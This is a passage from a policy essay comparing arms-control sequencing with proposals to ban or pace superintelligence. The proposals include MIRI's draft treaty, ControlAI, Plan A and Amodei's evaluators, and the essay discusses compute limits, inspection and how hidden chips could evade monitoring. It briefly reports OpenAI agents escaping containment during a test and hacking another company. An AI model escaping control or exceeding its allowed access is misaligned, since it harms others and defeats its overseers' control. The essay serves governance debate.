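In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day procedure at the end of August, and UN sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China disputed their validity. The procedure was due to expire three weeks later, on Termination Day, so the Europeans had a strong reason to use it even though talks with Iran were continuing.

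Negotiators returned to a step-by-step approach in February 2026. Iran's atomic energy chief said it could dilute its 60 per cent uranium if other governments lifted sanctions, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Signals Willingness to Dilute Enriched Uranium in Exchange for Sanctions Relief*. The Bulgarian newspaper report *Пробив в преговорите САЩ-Иран* says that after talks in Geneva, the Omani mediator announced that Iran had agreed not to stockpile any enriched uranium and that the parties could settle everything within three months. Within weeks the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

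Any new schedule would start from a worse position than the 2015 one did. Before the 2025 war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA could not say how much remained or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In November 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) describes talks deadlocked over the stockpile, but *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik,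 quotes Iran's foreign ministry denying any recent nuclear talks.

### What the order of steps explains

Chemical disarmament continued after states missed their deadlines because one state's delay did not release another from its duties. In the Korean and Iranian agreements, each side acted in exchange for steps by the other. That gave both sides a reason to perform, but it also made a late reactor or a reimposed sanction grounds for stopping. Linking steps seems to work best when the steps are small and quick, as in the 2013 interim deal, and worst when one side has to wait eight or ten years for what it was promised. A schedule that long will outlast the term of the American president who agreed to it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention as a treaty but did not approve the Agreed Framework or the Iran plan.

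North Korea could undo its freeze in weeks, which made the freeze easier to accept but also easier to abandon. Iran made cuts that took much longer to undo, so it was more exposed than the United States when the Americans left the nuclear deal. A government that has watched this will probably ask for American concessions that are as hard to withdraw as its own, and the United States has few to offer.

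Inspectors were good at confirming what they could count, such as tonnes of mustard gas or centrifuges in a hall. They could not tell whether a country had declared everything, whatever order the steps came in. The 2007 plan for North Korea left that question for later and Syria's settlement tried to answer it at the start, but neither resolved it.

None of these governments was asked to give up a decisive weapon that it alone possessed, as the United States was in 1946. The order of steps was also never the only influence on the outcome. Russia was short of money, and Syria was in a civil war. North Korea hid a second programme and may have wanted the bomb more than anything it was offered in return. The Iran plan collapsed after the United States withdrew under a president who disliked its contents as well as its timing.

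## AI proposals for one binding prohibition

Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Gromyko's convention would have required the United States to destroy weapons it already had, but a ban on superintelligence would not require this of any country. Some campaigners and researchers want governments to agree to ban it now, before they settle anything else about AI. The main proposals come from ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have written a full draft treaty.

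### ControlAI's prohibition

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, proposed in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and seek an agreement under which every member would do the same. Development of other AI could continue. In a September article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness.

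He thinks governments could monitor a ban because advanced AI depends on a few companies and very large data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and the data centres are easy to see from space. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

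Miotti does not say how much computing power would be illegal, who would inspect, what would happen to a member that cheated, or how the ban might end. A magazine article can't settle all of that, but the 1946 talks failed over questions of this kind. He was more specific in 2023, when he helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision banned developing AI with more than a set amount of computing power.

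ControlAI's longer plans also have phases. In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, countries would pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing Phase 0. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, individual countries would act first and then build pressure for a treaty, and in September Miotti wrote that the international effort should start with bilateral agreements. ControlAI wants a single prohibition, but countries would adopt it one at a time, and the first would have no promise that the rest would follow.

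In *Cold War to Code War* (2024), ControlAI drew a more cautious lesson from 1946. It took the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and recommended starting with trust-building measures such as shared technical standards and outside audits. ControlAI now seems to think there is less time. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to control it.

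### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The MIRI text is much more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; republished in conference proceedings in July 2026) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would start the agreement, and other countries would join later.

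The first article bans developing or deploying superintelligence by any means. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Similarly, the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants' plan would have made any national uranium mine a violation, whatever its purpose.

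The limits refer to the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, get approval, use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Above 10²³, if the model is older than the agreement | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

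The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the proposal, nobody could keep a group of more than sixteen outside a monitored facility.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better training methods.

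The most intrusive part of the draft restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because better methods reduce the computation that training requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in nine days.

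### Inspectors, penalties and the end of the ban

A new Coalition Technical Body would monitor the declared facilities continuously. Any training run in the middle band would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would have to be at the site.

Members could also request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, or a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of veto. MIRI's researchers keep it because they think the agreement has to accommodate both powers' interests, and they expect each to watch the other with its own intelligence services.

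If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. The draft also lets any member act without the council's permission if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. As a last resort, that member could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

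This resembles Wallace's 1946 argument to Truman that a violation would leave other countries free to act, and it has the same weakness. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, whatever the treaty said about retaliation. The draft's precedents include the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025. Neither is very reassuring, since the United States invaded Iraq five years later and inspectors could not account for Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work.

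Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing AI models in monitored facilities, but could retrain them only a little. Nobody could recall models that developers had already published. A country that had not trained a large model of its own before the agreement could not train one afterwards, while the United States and China would keep theirs. Non-nuclear states accepted a similar inequality in the NPT.

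The ban would have no expiry date, and MIRI thinks it might need to last for decades. It suggests that governments could lift the ban once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to take development further. These conditions are about as vague as the test the UNAEC's majority set for American disarmament. In 1946 the vagueness would have let the United States keep its bombs, whereas under MIRI's draft both powers would stay under the same limits until both were satisfied.

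A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention North Korea, which left the NPT despite the sanctions that followed.

### Why supporters do not want to start smaller

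Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it. They propose limiting computation instead, only because governments can measure it. Since nobody knows how much computation is safe, they want the limit set well below any amount that might be dangerous. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* considers smaller steps that would keep the option of a shutdown open, but advises against them because "the situation is already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become clearer in time.

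If they are right, one of the main arguments for gradual agreements fails. Schelling's donors are safe because neither can lose more than one small gift at a time. But if AI companies develop more powerful systems in small steps, one of those steps might be irreversible, and nobody would know in advance which one.

Waiting would also make a later agreement harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models. Chips would also spread to more places. Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, but governments may build them as they come to see how much superintelligence matters.

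These are reasons to stop developing AI soon, but they do not show that governments must agree on every restriction at once. Governments could freeze the largest training runs first and negotiate about research afterwards. The danger is that talks drag on while companies train larger models. Gromyko's best argument was a similar complaint, that the American stockpile could keep growing during negotiations.

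Supporters of a ban also reject proposals for slower development, such as the "verified slowdown" described in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*, Sanders compared the AI race to driving toward a cliff, where slowing down is not enough. Miotti writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is probably too strong, because extra time could help researchers make AI safer, which is MIRI's own reason for wanting a halt. Scher and colleagues also accept that a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially.

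Another argument is that a definite line is easier to defend. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits prevent arguments about wording, citing a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under their proposal, however, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately for thirty days if he or she saw a security risk, after which both great powers would have to approve the change. That makes the limits hard to relax for commercial reasons, but governments would still have to argue about where to set them.

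### How far the ban and the inspections start together

Gromyko's convention had a deadline for destroying bombs but none for starting inspections. MIRI's draft would bring the ban and the inspection system into force on the same day, then give members 120 days to find their chips, move them into declared facilities and register them. The ban would therefore be in force for about four months before inspectors had a full list of what to inspect. That gap is much shorter than in any Soviet proposal of the 1940s, and it would matter less for the largest data centres, which Scher and colleagues think governments could locate in days or weeks.

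The draft sensibly says that if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. This is a much smaller demand than destroying a bomb, because the owner loses income but can turn the chips back on when inspectors have a better method or if the agreement collapses.

The disadvantage is that a country that cheats can turn its chips back on too, and Scher and colleagues admit that it might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If members instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth the risk. Gromyko's convention had a similar gap, because it would have left the American plants for making bomb material standing.

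Miotti's article is closer to the Soviet position of 1946. He is definite about the prohibition and confident that governments could verify it, but he does not say when verification would start.

MIRI's researchers also describe a slower route to their treaty. An appendix sets out six stages, and the treaty takes effect only in the fourth. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and would begin to track chips. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test methods of inspection. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

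The appendix calls this a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". MIRI, which does not expect countries to adopt the full agreement without earlier steps, presents a shorter version as a plausible path in its *Summary* (2026). The first three stages would not commit either government to the fourth, and either could stop after the exchange of reports. These stages are therefore separate, limited agreements that might lead to a single settlement.

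Scher and colleagues also considered registering chips in steps, with the largest data centres declared in the first ten days and the next largest in the following thirty. This would give inspectors time to hire staff and find the smaller sites, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

### Is the danger real enough?

In July 2026 a writer with decades of experience in computing replied to Miotti in Persuasion. The writer argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so it makes no sense to say that machines are about to exceed ours. The writer adds that programs have helped to write other programs for decades, and that self-improvement will level off as other processes do. The writer also argues that a ban might deprive humanity of the tools it needs against real threats. For example, the AI that could design a deadly virus might also help to develop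 a vaccine against it.

The first argument does little to weaken the proposals. MIRI's limits depend on counting operations rather than measuring intelligence, and a system could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people in every sense. The point that improvement will eventually level off adds little to the argument, because it could level off far above human ability, just as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster decades ago at speeds no bird can match.

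Recent events also make the reply look too optimistic. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the software the AI company Anthropic uses to build its next models, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Miotti mentions a group of OpenAI agents that escaped containment in the summer and hacked into another company. That incident shows that present systems can do serious damage outside their developers' control, but it is far from evidence that a future system would exterminate humanity.

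MIRI replies to doubters that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These numbers are guesses, because nobody has experience from which to calculate the odds. But being nearly certain that so many specialists are wrong would require strong evidence, and the reply in Persuasion offers none.

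The objection about lost benefits is more persuasive. MIRI's draft encourages specialised AI for medicine and self-driving cars, and would let the technical body approve larger training runs for such purposes. But a new general-purpose model that was much better at biology than today's would be illegal. If the danger turned out to be small, a thirty-year ban might have led to a great many preventable deaths.

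### Where the line is, and who might cross it in secret

Critics can also object that nobody can define superintelligence. ControlAI calls it AI that is more powerful than any individual, company or nation, which would be hard to apply in court. MIRI's count of operations is much clearer, but its draft also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and a researcher with a promising idea might not know whether the rule covered it until she had tried it. An international office would have to decide which research to restrict, and keep changing its list as the field developed.

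Officials would enforce the rule by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but roughly 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think a race is more dangerous to freedom because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

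Secret projects are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their figures, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, so a government might break the agreement before anyone noticed.

After those 12 days, however, it would have a model trained with less computation than DeepSeek-V3, not superintelligence. The same chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ operations, which GPT-4 exceeded in 2023. A project that went much further would need more chips and more staff, and any of those people might inform on it. The draft offers informants asylum and would let inspectors compare declared chips with manufacturers' sales records. All of this depends on the research ban, because if scientists in a secret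 laboratory kept finding better methods, the same hidden chips would become more dangerous every year.

### Whether the states that matter would sign

MIRI's researchers say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The agreement would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and President Trump does not seem inclined to do so. According to Berliner Zeitung, he wrote in mid-September 2026 that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that whoever won at AI would win.

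Support is growing among legislators. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States, and Sanders asked Trump and China's President Xi to negotiate a treaty. ControlAI counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers among its supporters. Later that month, leaders at the United Nations called for the race to slow down. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination in *Statement* but said the situation required practical solutions. None of these proposals and appeals commits the American or Chinese government to anything.

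Even if countries started with national laws, as ControlAI suggests, both the United States and China would need to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An American ban could still be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, since a government that meant to win the race would be unlikely to pass one. But Congress would have to accept losing the American lead without knowing whether China would respond.

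MIRI's researchers expect that a frightening accident or a change in public opinion could suddenly create the will to act, and they want a text ready for that moment. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. A crisis might well persuade the United States and China to negotiate, but it would have to be mild and early enough to leave them time to agree on a treaty and then spend 120 days registering chips.

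## AI proposals that proceed in steps

MIRI's draft treaty would require the United States and China to accept its main limits on the same day. Other proposals begin with steps that governments or companies might agree to sooner, and leave the harder restraints for later.

The most detailed step-by-step proposal is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a story about how governments could avoid both. According to a summary by the Japanese company Timewell, it came out on 9 July 2026 and covers 2027 to 2040.

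### From an agreement in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have arrived the same year. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. It begins with a pause on new models. A wider group of countries then joins, companies develop AI up to a capped level of ability, and the cap is lifted once they have shown that going further is safe.

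MIRI's draft would forbid superintelligence for as long as necessary, whereas Plan A would build it slowly. Companies would publish all their AI research, and dozens around the world would catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project wants this because it fears that, even if the race went well technically, a tiny group or one person might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months and could use them to take over. Slowing the leading companies would not remove that danger if they still led when the slowdown ended.

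The dates are part of the story and would not be written into a treaty. The team thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. Because it does not know how long is left, it wants governments to adopt something like Plan A soon. In the story, the governments act barely in time, but if the technology arrived in 2028, an agreement in 2029 would be too late.

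### Finding the chips and moving them

The essay *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would first have to find the world's advanced AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

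Once both countries were confident that they controlled almost all the chips, they would move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. New devices would monitor what the chips were doing, but engineers would need one or two years to get these ready. *Plan A*, a list of further work by a member of the team, also calls for the capacity to refit data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Some of the work on the list has begun.

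These figures are part of the reason the pause has to come first. If governments started work on the monitoring devices only when they signed the deal in 2029, the devices might not be ready until 2031, a year after superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Until then, each government would have to monitor the pause through its own intelligence services and crude signs, such as whether a data centre was drawing power.

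If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the 1.5 per cent that governments failed to find would amount to 300,000 chips. In 12 days, these could together do about thirty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. They would probably belong to many owners in many countries, so no single government would have them all, but a secret project could still be large.

Such a secret project would have to compete with licensed data centres holding about 65 times as many chips. If other countries discovered it, they could raise the cap on their own companies and probably overtake it. A strict ban would protect them less, because there would be no large legal industry to catch up with a cheat. But the protection depends on discovering the project in time, and the further the cap is below what companies could build, the more a secret project gains by ignoring it.

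Publishing all research has a similar drawback. It would let governments see how fast the field was moving and make it harder for one company to pull ahead in private. But it would also give a secret project every improvement in training methods, so the project would need fewer hidden chips each year. MIRI's draft would restrict such research for that reason, though restricted research is harder for other countries to see.

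### Who decides, and what happens if one side leaves

The chips move when both governments are confident that they have found nearly all of them, so the step is discretionary. Either government could delay it by saying that it was not yet confident, as any member of the executive committee could have done under the staged plan of 1956. Lifting the cap raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether companies have shown that more capable AI is safe. Open research would help, since independent scientists could examine the evidence, but Washington and Beijing could still interpret it differently.

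However, a deadlock would do less harm under Plan A than it did in the 1950s, when both sides kept building bombs while diplomats argued about the conditions for nuclear disarmament. Under Plan A, if a government refused to approve the next step once the pause had started, the pause or the cap would stay in place. The danger would be that a government got tired of waiting and withdrew.

Under Plan A, each country would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the deal to race ahead would risk losing its computers. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman says Chinese data centres might be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He thinks the idea treats both host countries as merely convenient locations.

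Friedman also argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike. Vulnerable data centres might tempt a government to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them after a false alarm. Their owner might feel it had to use them before losing them.

He is right about false alarms, but his comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the reward for striking first. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would still face its rival's missiles, so it would probably lose its own data centres in retaliation. A more serious danger is that a government expecting an attack within weeks might start the forbidden training run at once, hoping to finish before its data centres were destroyed.

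An exchange of strikes would also make hidden chips much more valuable. A secret project would have a small fraction of the world's computing power while the licensed data centres were working, but it might have most of what remained after both countries had destroyed each other's sites. A government with 100,000 hidden chips could therefore have a reason to want the deal to collapse, even though the plan is meant to deter countries from leaving.

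AI Futures Project presents the story as a recommendation, not as its best guess about the future. The team wrote it in detail to expose weaknesses that a shorter proposal would hide. The exercise can show that the steps fit together, but the team also decided what the governments in the story would do. Friedman accepts that countries can observe large data centres and chip factories, and that AI cooperation with China is possible. He mainly objects that the plan assumes away the political conflicts, for instance when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

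### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would start with something much smaller. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked another company that summer, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

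His first step is for every leading AI company to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They might come from an organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Banks already have government supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

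In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, and he does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

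Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also take the first step and admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding back abilities would not have prevented the incident that worried Amodei, because the OpenAI agents broke out during a test.

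Letting evaluators in is some evidence that a company intends to follow its safety rules, since a company that meant to ignore them would be less willing to have outsiders watching. But evaluators who can only observe and report still need somebody else to order a halt, and a company that invites them voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown arranged by the companies themselves could protect whichever one was ahead. That is a good reason to want laws, but it is not an argument against the evaluators.

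Amodei moved towards legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and outlined laws that would require companies to do the same, assess risks, and submit to testing and audits. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

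*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked governments to make preparations, and Amodei's September essay links to it where he states his goal. Preparation is easy to overlook because it restrains nobody. But if the monitoring devices in Plan A take up to two years to develop, governments that wanted them in 2029 would have to start by 2027, before agreeing on anything.

### Why both sides suspect a slowdown

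The third step would have to satisfy China, but Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips while it seeks cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he supports limits on both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

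The first reactions from the two governments were hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold American hegemony.

Some American critics make the opposite complaint. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas, including the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. China would therefore gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

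Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different parts of the proposal. If the leading companies alone slow down, the country behind them can catch up. If the United States also keeps that country short of chips, a slowdown might preserve the American lead for years. Negotiators would have to balance these effects, for example by easing some chip restrictions as China accepted inspectors. Amodei's plan would keep the restrictions, which leaves Washington with less to offer.

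NIPP also argues that arms control is the wrong model. Inspectors can count missiles and a treaty can cap their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can also count chips and chip factories, and Plan A and MIRI's draft both rely on this. The argument is therefore stronger against a treaty that limits what AI can do than against one that limits hardware.

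### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a small deal to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while China said it would take place in November, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports.

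On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would be or when negotiations would happen.

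The presidents talked about AI before the deadline, but news reports describe no separate session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether officials exchanged testing methods or whether both governments count the summit as the promised exchange.

Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had reached a much narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would also be nearly impossible to check, because an inspector could not tell from looking at a missile launcher whether an officer had thought about the order or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

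None of this slowed the race. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that after the summit Bessent said the best protection against foreign AI was for American companies "to maintain their substantial lead". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump repeated that whoever won at AI would win. In the same article Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, said the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage, which seems a fair summary of the American position.

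### An institution that grows, and a treaty that waits for danger

An international body could also start with easy tasks and take on harder ones later. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance with a future agreement. They compare it with existing bodies such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the study of the Baruch plan.

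Ho and colleagues also describe a separate commission, similar to the UN's climate panel, that would seek scientific agreement on the opportunities and risks. They present these institutions as models that could exist side by side, but governments could also set them up one after another, starting with the commission, then standards, then inspectors. The advantage is that a country could join for technical help long before it had to admit inspectors to its laboratories. The IAEA grew in a similar way, since it was already inspecting reactors when the NPT greatly expanded its duties.

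But AI may change too quickly for this to work. Standards that took five years to develop might apply to systems nobody used any more. Ho and colleagues expect the organisation would struggle to keep its standards up to date and to give countries a reason to join. They also think monitoring across major political divides would be very difficult, although safety could be a shared interest of rival powers.

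The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a conditional treaty in 2024. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would commit now but would have to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders only once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would decide when that point had been reached.

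This arrangement lets governments sign even if they disagree about the danger. A government that expects AI to stay harmless gives up little, because it doesn't expect the halt to happen. One that fears disaster gets a promise that others would not make if they had to stop today. Some companies have already adopted similar commitments for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, requires more safeguards as the company's models reach set levels of ability and risk.

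A conditional halt is difficult because it depends on somebody noticing the danger. The first people to see it would probably work for the company that built the model, which would have a strong commercial reason to call the result uncertain. Governments would also have to halt training when the leading country had the most to gain by continuing. They could not confirm that others had stopped unless inspectors were already in place, so the treaty would need unconditional inspection from the day it began, even if the halt was conditional.

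### Who is bound to take the next step

| Proposal | Type | First step | Who decides on the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Staged control, mostly discretionary | A US-China deal and a pause on new models | Both governments |
| Amodei's three steps | Separate commitments | Outside evaluators in AI companies | Each company, then each government |
| US-China dialogue | Separate limited agreement | Talks and an incident channel | Both governments |
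| Ho and colleagues' organisation, if built up by degrees | Separate limited agreements | Shared safety standards | Member states |
| Conditional treaty | Closest to a fixed sequence | A promise to halt at a defined danger | Safety institutes |

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of these proposals has a timetable that would bind governments. The conditional treaty comes closest, since it would fix the obligation and the event that triggers it, but officials would have to interpret the event. Plan A could move closer to a fixed sequence if negotiators wrote its tests into the treaty, for example by requiring that chips move within six months of auditors accounting for 98 per cent of them. Governments would then argue about a number and how to measure it, which is easier to settle than whether they feel confident.

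### Building the inspection system first

The best reason to proceed in steps is that nobody has yet verified an AI agreement between rival powers. The monitoring devices in Plan A do not exist in a finished form. MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot understand. This is workable, but it makes the agreement much more expensive, and so less likely, than good monitoring would. If the United States and China tested the devices at a few data centres first, they could find the faults while a mistake would do them little harm.

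Evaluators in companies could also help develop inspection methods. A team that spends a year inside Anthropic or OpenAI should learn which records matter and how a company might conceal a training run. China would not accept an American non-profit's word about American companies, but its own inspectors could use the same methods.

Small exchanges may also reveal something about intentions, as Acheson hoped in 1946. Using an incident channel would reveal more than agreeing to one, which reveals very little because a government with bad intentions would agree too. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and China reported it before anyone else knew, China would embarrass itself and give its rival useful information. A government that planned to win the race in secret would be unlikely to do that. The first serious incident will therefore be a better test of the dialogue than the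 number of meetings.

### Early steps while the race continues

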